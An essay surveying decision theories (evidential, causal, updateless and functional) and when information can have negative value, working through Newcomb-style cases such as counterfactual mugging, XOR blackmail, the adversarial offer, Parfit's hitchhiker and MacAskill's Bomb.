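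Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision, and that standard EDT, unlike standard CDT, breaks this rule. In his analysis, a CDT agent keeps betting on the Yankees and makes a profit overall. A UDT agent could decide in advance to bet on the Yankees whatever the forecast, and then hear the forecast without harm.

Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, defend EDT and call the example "subtly incoherent". Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, also find it odd that anyone could predict whether a bet will win, and that the argument concerns only long-run results. The example works only if the agent's plan allows the forecaster to make a true announcement whichever team is going to win. Suppose an agent plans to bet on the Yankees if it hears "win" and on the Red Sox if it hears "lose". Whenever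 the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would lead the agent to place a bet that makes the announcement false, so no forecaster could be reliable with that agent.

Some refusals to look don't depend on the dispute between EDT and CDT. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. An observer can tell where the hand points only to within one place. Two bets are available, one on odd and one on even, and each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, the observer thinks odd and even are equally likely, so they buy neither bet.

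Suppose the hand points to 53. A glance narrows the possibilities to 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the observer gives "even" a probability of two thirds and pays 60 cents for the losing bet. The same happens wherever the hand points. The observer can work this out in advance and would pay up to 60 cents not to look. Knowing how the trick works doesn't help after the glance. Someone who could tell that their evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54" could infer that the hand was at 53, but a glance doesn't give such precise knowledge of one's own evidence.

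The clock example depends on a disputed account of perception. If a glance makes the observer 80% confident in the hand's true position and 10% confident in each neighbouring position, looking helps. Looking hurts only if each neighbouring position gets more than 25%, which Ahmed and Salow think is possible for some observers. Their other example is an agent who violates expected utility theory by caring about risk across a whole gamble. This agent may pay to choose before learning which part of the gamble is still possible. Ahmed and Salow conclude that the safest advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking is a way to do that. An observer who could stick to a policy of buying neither bet would lose nothing by looking at the clock.

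### Does evidential theory manage the news?

In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis made the more general charge that EDT recommends managing the news, which means acting so as to receive good news about things one can't affect, and that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* illustrates the causal theorist's complaint with two boxes that always have the same contents. If a perfect predictor expected the agent to take the left box, both boxes contain $100. If it expected the agent to take the right box, both contain $10. An EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see inside both boxes would think the agent was wasting money, since the right box contains the same amount.

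Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right that EDT manages the news, but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong case to show it. FDT also recommends taking one box there, and it doesn't manage the news. Its formula for expected utility has the same form as CDT's. Both theories hold fixed whatever the agent can't influence, and they differ only about whether that includes the prediction. A causal theorist may think FDT is wrong about this, but that would be a mistake about what a decision can influence, not a preference for good news. Gallow's boxes have the same limitation as a test, since an FDT agent would also take the left one.

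Isaacs and Levinstein therefore wanted a case in which EDT disagrees with both CDT and FDT. In their example, captors hold a man named John and privately toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they will free him, and if it lands tails they will torture him. While he waits, he goes through two rounds:

1. In each round, a light flashes red or green. After tails it is red with a probability of 90%, and after heads with a probability of 10%.
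2. If the light is red, John may pay $1 to fix the device so that it will show red in any later round. If it is green, he has nothing to decide.
3. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it.

John now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. He is certain that he makes the same decision whenever he sees a red light. He cares a little about money and far more about avoiding torture.

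If John never pays, the expected number of red lights over the two rounds is 1.8 after tails and 0.2 after heads. 90% of the red lights he might be looking at follow tails, so his probability of torture is 90%. If he always pays, he adds a red light whenever the first round is red and the second would have been green. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 after tails and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 after heads. The expected numbers become 1.89 and 0.29, and the proportion following tails falls to 1.89 ÷ 2.18, or about 86.7%.

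An EDT agent in John's place therefore pays. Conditional on paying, torture is about three percentage points less likely, and that outweighs a dollar. But the coin has already landed, and payers are tortured as often as non-payers. Paying only makes the red light weaker evidence about whether John will be tortured. Unlike the agent who buys a blindfold in transparent Newcomb, he has no later decision that the information could make worse.

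Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his money, because neither his act nor the output of his decision procedure affects the coin. A UDT agent also refuses to pay, because by the prior, the chance of torture is 50% under either policy, and the policy of paying costs $1.09 on average. An EDT agent that chose its policy before the first light and didn't update afterwards would refuse for the same reason. In this case, John would keep his money if he either took a different view of what a choice controls or chose his policy from the prior.

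Defenders of EDT have several possible replies. One is to dispute how John should update when he doesn't know which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that when he sees a red light, he should learn only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays, so EDT no longer recommends paying. Isaacs and Levinstein respond by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. They argue that on all the major views about such evidence, the probability is then 90% or 86.7%, depending on whether he pays.

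A defender of EDT could also require that a choice still look best once the agent knows it will make it, a condition called ratifiability. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would probably change EDT's verdict, but they are sceptical of the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option. The tickle defence doesn't help, since what matters is the choice John actually makes, and he can't learn more about it from any prior urge. Isaacs and Levinstein also offer a version with twins who are sure to choose alike, for anyone who objects to the memory loss. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, prefers to reserve the word "ostrich-like" for theories that recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend this. His point about the word is fair, but it doesn't give John a good reason to pay.

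### A letter from a blackmailer

In XOR blackmail, reading a letter can cost an EDT agent money. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, gives a version in which a blackmailer who knows everything tells the agent that either it will send the blackmailer $100 or it has a lesion that will harm it later in life, but not both. Logicians call this kind of "or" XOR. Suppose the blackmailer writes whenever this message is true, 1% of people have the lesion, and the harm is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

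An EDT agent that reads the letter pays, because paying proves that it doesn't have the lesion. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't remove a lesion. The letter reaches EDT agents only when they are healthy, so the 99% without the lesion each lose $100. Including the harm from the lesion, EDT agents lose $10,099 on average, while agents who refuse lose $10,000, all of it from the lesion. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $99 in advance to have someone throw away its mail. A UDT agent can read the letter and keep the $100, although it then learns that it has the lesion.

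Casper points out that neither the tickle defence nor ratifiability rescues EDT here, since an agent with perfect self-knowledge would still pay. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the case supports Lewis's charge. They consider their own example stronger because John only has to predict himself, and because he tampers with the signal that brings him bad news.

### An offer that a causal agent would rather not hear about

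CDT agents can also pay for ignorance, as Schwarz's examples with the window and the note showed. Oesterheld and Conitzer's "adversarial offer" makes the problem harder to dismiss, because the agent could avoid any loss by doing nothing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Any box the buyer takes therefore has only a 25% chance of holding the money, so buying is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT recommends buying nothing, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think FDT and other theories that take one box in Newcomb's problem do too.

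A CDT buyer instead starts with its probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ that the seller predicted it would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2, respectively. Box 1 holds money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box holds money with probability ½ or more. The agent expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box and buys it. Once it has paid, it treats its choice as evidence of what the seller predicted and regrets the purchase.

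Now suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will present the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A CDT agent forecasts its own Tuesday purchase as it would any other event and expects to lose 25 cents, so it pays the 20. It has now lost money for certain, although it could have refused both the cancellation and the boxes and lost nothing.

In this version, the agent pays to avoid an option rather than a fact, but a small change turns it into a case about knowledge. A shop displays two boxes every day at $1 each. On nine days out of ten, both are empty, and on the other day a predictor has stocked them as in the adversarial offer. An agent that doesn't know which kind of day it is values a box at no more than 0.1 × $3 = $0.30, so it buys nothing. If a CDT agent is told that the predictor has stocked the boxes today, it buys one. The evening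 before, it values being told at 0.1 × −$0.25, so it would pay up to 2.5 cents a day not to hear. An EDT or UDT agent loses nothing by hearing, because it won't buy a box either way.

The seller needs very little accuracy to make money, which matters because some defenders of CDT may object that nobody could predict a buyer this well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put any amount between $2 and $2.22 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The buyer will still think one of the boxes is worth more than a dollar, and she will profit on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it had lost.

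A buyer does better by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller can't predict, which gives an even chance of the $3 and an average profit of 50 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a seller who can see whether the buyer is tossing a coin could empty both boxes in that case. A buyer who follows CDT would then avoid the coin and go back to picking a box and losing money.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the version of CDT that they use. It evaluates the boxes by the probabilities the agent held before deliberating, whereas he thinks an option must look best at the moment of choice. No option does, because leaning towards either box makes that box look worse, and declining makes both look good. In his view, the agent should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average, does better than an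 EDT agent and has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, defends CDT in a related way against other alleged counterexamples. He argues that their author made agents choose before processing all the available information about what their acts would cause.

Schwarz's answer is weaker if the seller can foresee how the indecision ends, for instance because the buyer is a computer program that she can run. In that case, no choice or state of indecision is stable. He suggests that buying nothing may still be better than buying a box, or that rationality may not settle what to do. He also thinks it may be all right for an agent to pay 20 cents on Monday if it knows that it is inclined to buy a box foolishly on Tuesday.

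Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the Monday payment worse than EDT's change of mind in transparent Newcomb, because the EDT agent changes its mind after seeing inside a box, while nothing comparable happens to the CDT agent between Monday and Tuesday. They also examine a version of CDT in which the agent follows the policy on Tuesday that it would have committed to on Monday. This agent does not pay the 20 cents, because a policy of refusing both offers leaves it 20 cents better off. But it still buys a box if there is no Monday decision and the seller has already made her prediction.

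## How can an updateless agent learn the fact and keep the gain?

In transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, while a UDT agent looks into the boxes, takes only box B, as it would have blindfolded, and gets the million. The same works in many other cases, because someone who knows a fact can usually still act as they would have without it. Savage made this point about ordinary choices. For an agent that chooses its policy using its prior, the point also holds when others have predicted the policy, and the proof is short.

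### The proof

Suppose an agent will act once and may first make an observation *e* that depends on which possible world *w* is real. An informed agent can follow any policy that assigns an act to each possible observation. These policies form the set Π₁. An ignorant agent can't tell which observation it would have made, so it can follow only the policies that assign the same act to every observation. These form a smaller set, Π₀.

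Let V(π) stand for Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π), the expected payoff by the prior that UDT maximises.

The proof has four premises:

1. Every policy in Π₀ is also in Π₁, because an informed agent can do the same thing whatever it learns.
2. The probabilities P(w) and the payoffs U(w, π) are the same whether the agent that follows π is informed or ignorant.
3. The agent chooses the available policy with the highest V, using the prior and not the probabilities it holds after the observation.
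4. The agent then does what that policy prescribes.

Let π\* be the best policy in Π₀. By premise 1 the informed agent could follow π\* too, and by premise 2 it would be worth just as much. Therefore

max V(π) over Π₁ ≥ V(π\*) = max V(π) over Π₀

By premises 3 and 4, an informed agent can expect the amount on the left, and an ignorant agent can expect the amount on the right. The value of information is the left amount minus the right, so it can't be negative.

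Statisticians and economists know the comparison of sets from a theorem David Blackwell published in 1951. In the version given in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), one source of information is more informative than another exactly when an agent using the first can reproduce any pattern of behaviour that the second allows. The theorem extends the argument to agents who are only partly ignorant. For example, someone who knows tomorrow's weather can imitate someone who hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time by rolling a ten-sided die and acting on the wrong weather whenever it shows 1 or 2.

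*Complementary Information Sources* (2026) also proves the converse. If an agent with one source can't imitate an agent with another in this way, the other source is worth more for some decision.

Blackwell's theorem, like Good's, concerns payoffs that depend only on the state and the act. The proof above allows U(w, π) to depend on the whole policy, including what it prescribes for observations the agent doesn't make in world *w*. It therefore covers cases where a predictor reads the policy and rewards or penalises any part of it. Good's argument doesn't cover such cases, because choosing the best act separately for each observation may not produce the best policy.

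This is why the agent must use its prior to choose a policy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that selecting a policy while conditioning on one's observations doesn't have the desired effect. Such an agent would rank policies only by their results in the worlds it still considered possible.

An agent that chooses a policy also does at least as well, judged by the prior, as an agent that updates, since whatever the updating agent would do after each observation is itself a policy in Π₁. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it had conditioned on its observations, but an agent that conditions can't always act as if it had selected a policy.

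### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009. An imaginary predictor called Omega, which never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the agent loses the toss, Omega asks it for $100. If the agent wins, Omega gives it a prize, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. The agent first hears about the game when Omega announces the loss and asks for the money.

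Nesov's prize was $10,000. With a prize of $1,000, which the researcher Martín Soto uses in discussing the case, the two possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Payoff after losing | Payoff after winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450. But when Omega asks for the money, the agent knows that it has lost. An updating agent compares −$100 for paying with $0 for refusing, and refuses. This holds under both CDT and EDT, because paying neither causes the prize nor is evidence of getting it. Omega foresees the refusal, so this agent would have received nothing even if it had won the toss.

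The updating agent might do better if it didn't know the result. Suppose Omega offers to keep the result secret until the agent has given a binding answer. "Yes" means that the agent will pay if it has lost, and Omega awards the prize after a win if it predicted a "yes". An EDT agent would say yes, since that answer is excellent evidence that Omega predicted it, and would expect $450. If it heard the result first, it would expect $0, so it should be willing to pay up to $450 to keep the result secret until it answers. A CDT agent would say yes only if it could answer before Omega made the prediction, because only then could its answer cause Omega to award the prize.

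Nesov also considers a more ordinary remedy, in which an agent that knows about the game in advance signs a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. But his agent learns of the game too late to do this.

A UDT agent doesn't need the contract or the secrecy. It compares the two policies using a prior that gives the coin even odds, finds that paying has an expected value $450 higher, and hands over the $100. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an agent that finds its best policy before considering any input and then remembers it. When the agent learns that it has lost, it looks up its response to that news instead of choosing a policy again.

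In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai's agent can safely ignore a possible world only if the agent never receives its present input there and that world doesn't otherwise depend on its answer. The winning branch depends on its answer through Omega's prediction, so the agent can't ignore that branch.

Read literally, the original TDT recommends refusing to pay, because it conditions on having lost the coin toss. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer undefined, but reports an argument by Yudkowsky that an agent who will face the offer repeatedly should pay, to improve its chance of a prize in the next round. A CDT agent could accept that reason too. The argument doesn't apply to Nesov's case, in which the agent will never meet Omega again.

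### A card that Alice should hide

A similar problem can arise without anyone like Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, although nobody tells the player what they have predicted about her. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high. He does best by stating it honestly, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

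If Alice draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she would do this, he will infer that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she hides every card and Bob knows it, he will say 50% and she will lose only 25 cents.

An updating Alice who sees a low card shows it, because she no longer considers a high card possible. She would pay up to 25 cents to play without looking, because she would leave the card face down if she hadn't seen it. A UDT Alice can look at the low card and still hide it.

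### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss a case they credit to Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take the agent to the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the promise, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

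Once they reach the city, CDT and EDT agents gain nothing by paying. If they can foresee this, they can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them behind 99% of the time. Their expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent whose policy is to pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. UDT and FDT agents therefore pay.

The EDT agent does badly here because it will know it is safe when it decides whether to pay. Suppose it slept through the journey and had to authorise the payment before opening its eyes, with the money leaving its account only if it had arrived. It would authorise the payment, because doing so would be good evidence that it was in the city. If the driver could foresee this, the EDT agent would value the arrangement at $979,010. A UDT agent would pay even after seeing that it was in the city.

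Yudkowsky and Soares consider this problem equivalent to transparent Newcomb, with the lift in place of the million. They find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. This may be because refusing to pay the driver betrays someone who saved your life, whereas nobody feels they owe the predictor anything. That could be a good moral reason to treat the cases differently, but neither calculation includes it.

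### Does a rational agent ever need to avoid a fact?

Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to support a general argument for FDT. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect to lose by learning, and an EDT agent that buys a blindfold violates this principle. FDT agents don't assign negative value to information. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a side effect of the agents always acting as they would have precommitted to act. They say the argument gets its force from the agents' results, and think it would be plausible to endorse self-blinding if people really needed it to get more of what they wanted.

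Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, that an updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant of anything. He was replying to Soto, who had argued that agents face a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of not updating. In Yudkowsky's view, an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. This may mean forgoing the act that looks best given what it now knows, but he denied that rationality ever required that act. He allowed one exception, for a perverse agent that punishes others specifically for learning something and loses by doing so. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but doubted that they can reliably decide in advance which facts to act on.

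Another participant in the discussion proposed using the value of information to find mistakes in a policy. If a program calculates that an observation would have negative value, the calculation should reveal at least one situation in which the program would misuse the observation. Its designers can then change its response in that situation, in the worst case to whatever it would have done in ignorance. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the loss of $450 comes entirely from refusing to pay after losing the toss, so changing that response removes the loss.

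The proof implies that if information has negative value even though payoffs depend only on the world and the policy, the agent must have failed to choose the best policy or to carry it out.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) gives a related result about data that other people will act on. More informative data can hurt under a decision rule only if the rule sometimes fails to choose the best act for the updated probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, however, the EDT agent chooses the best act for its updated probabilities and does worse as a result. The remedy there is to stop choosing acts that way, because the prize depends on what the agent would do if the coin landed the other way.

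A negative value of information doesn't always mean the agent has a bad policy, though. In Schwarz's window example, changing the agent's later choice wouldn't help, because the predictor responds to whether it expects the agent to look.

### When the proof applies

An updateless agent can rely on learning a fact without losing what ignorance would have brought only under certain conditions:

- Other people respond to the agent's policy, and not to the mere fact that it knows.
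- They can predict the policy well enough to respond to it.
- The agent can work out the policy from a suitable prior.

Premise 2 can be false if other people respond to knowledge itself. In the card game, if Bob fines Alice a dollar for looking at her card, she loses that dollar whatever she does with the card, so the payoffs of her policies depend on whether she is informed.

People may also respond to what an agent knows because they can't see its policy. Suppose Bob can see whether Alice has looked at her card, but assumes that anyone who has looked would show a low card. If she looks and hides her card, he will be certain that it is high. Her best policy after looking is therefore to show low cards, which costs her 50 cents on average. If she leaves the card face down without looking, she loses only 25 cents, so a UDT Alice should choose not to look, even though she would have been willing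 to hide every card.

More generally, Gossner (2010) proves in *Ability and knowledge* that giving a player more information in a game gives them a broader set of strategies, and that a broader set of strategies can always be represented as more information. Having more strategies can hurt a player if it changes what others expect them to do, as it does when Bob knows that Alice has looked.

Alice would do best if she could look at her card in secret. She could then show a low card and lose nothing, or hide a high one and lose 25 cents, for an average loss of 12.5 cents.

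In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) proves a more general result about equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. He argues that the usual examples of harmful information mistakenly compare equilibria from two different games. If both situations are parts of one larger game, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same can't be worse off in equilibrium. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) describes this result as applying to a player whose rivals don't know the player is informed. An updateless agent doesn't need this secrecy if its rivals can also see its policy.

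Omega's predictions needn't be perfect. If Omega is right a fraction *r* of the time, the policy of paying is worth 500*r* − 50 dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − *r*). Paying is better if *r* exceeds 55%, or 50.5% with Nesov's original prize. If Omega is less accurate than this, a UDT agent refuses, but so would an EDT agent that didn't know the result, so the UDT agent misses no gain from ignorance.

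*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a similar threshold in a simulation of Newcomb's problem. The predictor reads the agent's probability of taking one box. With the payoffs used, taking both boxes is best if the predictor's accuracy is below about 55%. The agent, which chooses among policies, consistently found the best one.

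The choice of prior matters too. *Embedded Agency* points out that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation, which is true by assumption if the prior includes them all. Nesov's agent had never heard of the game, so it must work out what its earlier probabilities imply about a game like this. It also needs a prior that doesn't treat the loss as nearly certain. If the prior probability of winning is *h*, paying has an expected value of 1,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*) dollars, which is positive only if *h* is greater than one eleventh.

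A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival predictor, No-mega, that asks for nothing and rewards only agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose No-mega's reward is also $1,000, and the agent will meet No-mega with probability *n* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is then worth 450(1 − *n*) dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000*n*. The agent should pay only if *n* is less than 9/29, or about 31%. A UDT agent that has met Omega must still consider No-mega, because its policy for Omega also determines what No-mega would have given it. UDT doesn't specify what prior probability the agent should assign to meeting No-mega.

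The agent must also recognise which predictions depend on its policy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who predicts an agent's behaviour from a copy of its original source code. A version of CDT that selects policies still pays this blackmailer, because it treats a prediction based on the old code as beyond its control. UDT is meant to avoid this mistake by considering what follows logically from the agent's choice as well as what the choice causes.

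Even with a good prior, finding the best policy may take too much computation. McAllister's procedure compares every mapping from inputs to outputs. With two acts and 100 possible observations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ mappings, so a real agent would need a shortcut. If Omega's coin is a mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of pi, the agent must also avoid calculating the result before choosing its policy.

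## Is it rational to act on an ignorance one no longer has?

When Omega asks for $100 in counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent knows it has lost the toss. It pays anyway because paying is part of the best policy according to its prior. The main philosophical objection to updateless theories is that this is irrational, since the agent accepts a certain loss for a prize it knows it won't get. If the objection is right, an updateless agent that learns a fact can keep the benefit of not knowing it only by sometimes acting irrationally.

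### The argument for paying

With a prize of $1,000, a defender of paying can argue as follows:

1. Before the toss, paying if asked was the best policy. It was worth $450 on average, while refusing was worth nothing.
2. The agent's preferences have not changed since then. It has only learned how the coin landed.
3. If a policy was best beforehand and the agent's preferences have not changed, it is rational to do what the policy prescribes.

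It follows that the agent should pay.

Nesov's agent first hears of the game after losing, so it never judged the policy best before it lost, and the first premise depends on which prior the agent uses. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and defends paying, accepts that a UDT agent should refuse if its prior already includes the loss. He adds that only someone who knew the result would have reason to build an agent with that prior. He also thinks that how much information belongs in a prior is partly subjective. The argument therefore works for an agent with a suitable prior, but it doesn't show that an agent with a different prior is making a mistake.

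Whether the agent's preferences have stayed the same depends on what it cares about. UDT gives the agent a fixed utility function over whole possible worlds, and losing a coin toss doesn't change it. But a person may care about how things go for them in the situation they turn out to be in. Philosophers call such preferences indexical. Before the toss, this person wants to be a payer, because they might be about to win. After losing, they still want things to go well "for me, here", but those words now refer only to someone who has lost. Dai thinks that humans seem to have indexical values, and that this helps explain why UDT's recommendations strike many people as bizarre.

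An agent with fixed preferences and a suitable prior must still accept that every act the best policy prescribes is rational. One reason to accept this is that "What should I do if I lose?" and "I have lost, so what should I do?" look like the same question asked at different times. However, the first question is ambiguous when asked before the toss. If it means which act is best supposing the agent has lost, the answer is to keep the $100. If it means which instruction to include in a policy that Omega will read, the answer is to pay.

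Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, considers a weaker principle: a rational agent can rationally carry out any plan it can rationally choose. He limits it to cases in which the agent learns nothing relevant between its choices, and some forms of CDT violate it even in those cases. The argument for paying needs a stronger principle, because the agent facing Omega has learned that it lost.

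The philosopher William MacAskill denies that an act is rational just because it follows from the best policy. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he distinguishes a standard for judging choices from a procedure for making them. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but players do better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. A good rule of thumb can still lead to a losing move in an unusual position. MacAskill suggests using CDT to judge acts, rules and kinds of person separately. On this view, it can be right to become someone who pays even if paying is wrong when the time comes.

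### A bomb in the box

MacAskill's best-known example is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking that box means burning to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. She put the bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one, and otherwise kept both boxes empty. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note in which she wrote that she had predicted the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so it has no reputation to protect.

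FDT tells the agent to take the left box. In the version given in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in that box. An agent whose policy is to take the left box anyway will almost always find it empty. It burns to death only if the predictor errs, so if *L* is how bad that death is in dollars, its expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × *L*. An agent whose policy is to take the right box on seeing a bomb will almost always see one and lose $100. Judged by the prior, the policy of taking the left box is better unless *L* is more than about $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶.

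The policy is reasonable by ordinary standards, even if no sum of money makes up for being burned alive. Most people would drive across town to save $100, and the drive is far more likely to kill them than this predictor is to make a mistake. The hard part is accepting that one should still carry out the policy when the bomb is in front of one.

MacAskill proposes that an agent that is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The agent in front of the bomb knows that it will burn to death if it takes the left box and lose $100 if it takes the right. By this principle, it should take the right box, as CDT and EDT also recommend. MacAskill considers FDT's answer, which is to take the left box, worse than even the least plausible recommendations of its rivals.

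UDT recommends taking the left box despite the bomb only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. Dai pointed out that if the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left holds a bomb. The agent then pays $100 only when the predictor errs, and UDT's recommendation is the same as MacAskill's.

If the simulation did see a bomb, an agent that sees one can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Dai thinks a selfish agent could then reason that it should take the right box, because the left box will kill it if it is real, and its choice won't affect its own future if it is the simulation. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function has no marker for "me". In effect, it makes the agent altruistic towards its copies. Dai regards this as a problem for applying UDT to humans,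 though not necessarily to AI systems, since their designers needn't give them selfish values.

Demski replies that MacAskill judges the act after the draw, when he should judge the policy before the draw. He compares the agent to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by its average result over everything that could have happened. Two later posts, *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), also defend taking the left box.

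The comparison with the gambler leaves out the most disturbing part of the example, which is that the agent can still save its life for $100. A gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide. Demski can answer that an agent willing to pay to save itself would almost certainly have had to pay the $100 anyway. That is true, but the dispute is about whether an agent that already sees the bomb should care how such agents usually fare.

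MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs also has a drawback. It implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should refuse to pay once it has reached the city, so a driver who can foresee this will usually leave the hitchhiker in the desert. MacAskill can say that the hitchhiker should have made itself the kind of person who pays, but he can't say that paying is the right act unless the hitchhiker cares about something besides the money and its own survival. Anyone who thinks a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay must reject the principle.

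MacAskill also argues that judging choices by a prior gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both kinds and preferred hummus. He thinks the prior would still favour avocado. Demski replied that this confuses a policy with a single act. If the prior probability of preferring avocado was 60%, a policy of always choosing avocado gives the person their favourite 60% of the time, while choosing whichever they turn out to like does so every time. UDT therefore recommends hummus. Demski is right, and Bomb is a better objection because a policy's value there can't be divided into a separate part for each observation.

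Another worry is whether the predictor ran the agent's computation at all. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. He thinks that whether it performs the same computation as ours depends on what the sign means to its users, and that there is no deeper fact. If so, there may be no fact about which predictions FDT should treat as depending on the agent's choice. Demski accepts that this is a serious problem for FDT, but he doesn't think the answer in Bomb depends on solving it. One can write Bomb as a single-player game with stated odds for every branch and look for the policy with the highest average payoff.

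### Blackmail and the measure of success

Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, made a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his main example, a man has done something that would ruin him if made public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the man will never be in such a situation again. FDT tells him to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because it is too late for the man to avoid the threat.

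FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is very reliable. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of paying costs at most $1, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 whenever she threatens a refuser by mistake. Refusing is the better policy only if she makes that mistake with fewer than about one refuser in a million. As in Bomb, FDT requires the agent to accept a disaster that its policy made extremely unlikely.

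Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. But he denies that FDT agents' greater success settles the matter, because success can be measured in more than one way. Among people who receive the blackmailer's threat, CDT agents lose only $1 while FDT agents are ruined, but FDT agents do better among all the people she might have threatened. He prefers to compare how well theories do across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that measure.

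One commenter replied that if predictions are perfect, the situations in which FDT does worse are logically impossible, because nobody would have threatened an FDT agent. Schwarz answered that his predictors are reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent can still be threatened. Another defender argued that someone who receives the threat might exist only in the blackmailer's forecast, and that refusing to pay would be a sign that they do. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His reply seems fair if the blackmailer relies on gossip or psychology, but it is weaker if she runs a detailed simulation, because a simulated person might be just as sure that they are real.

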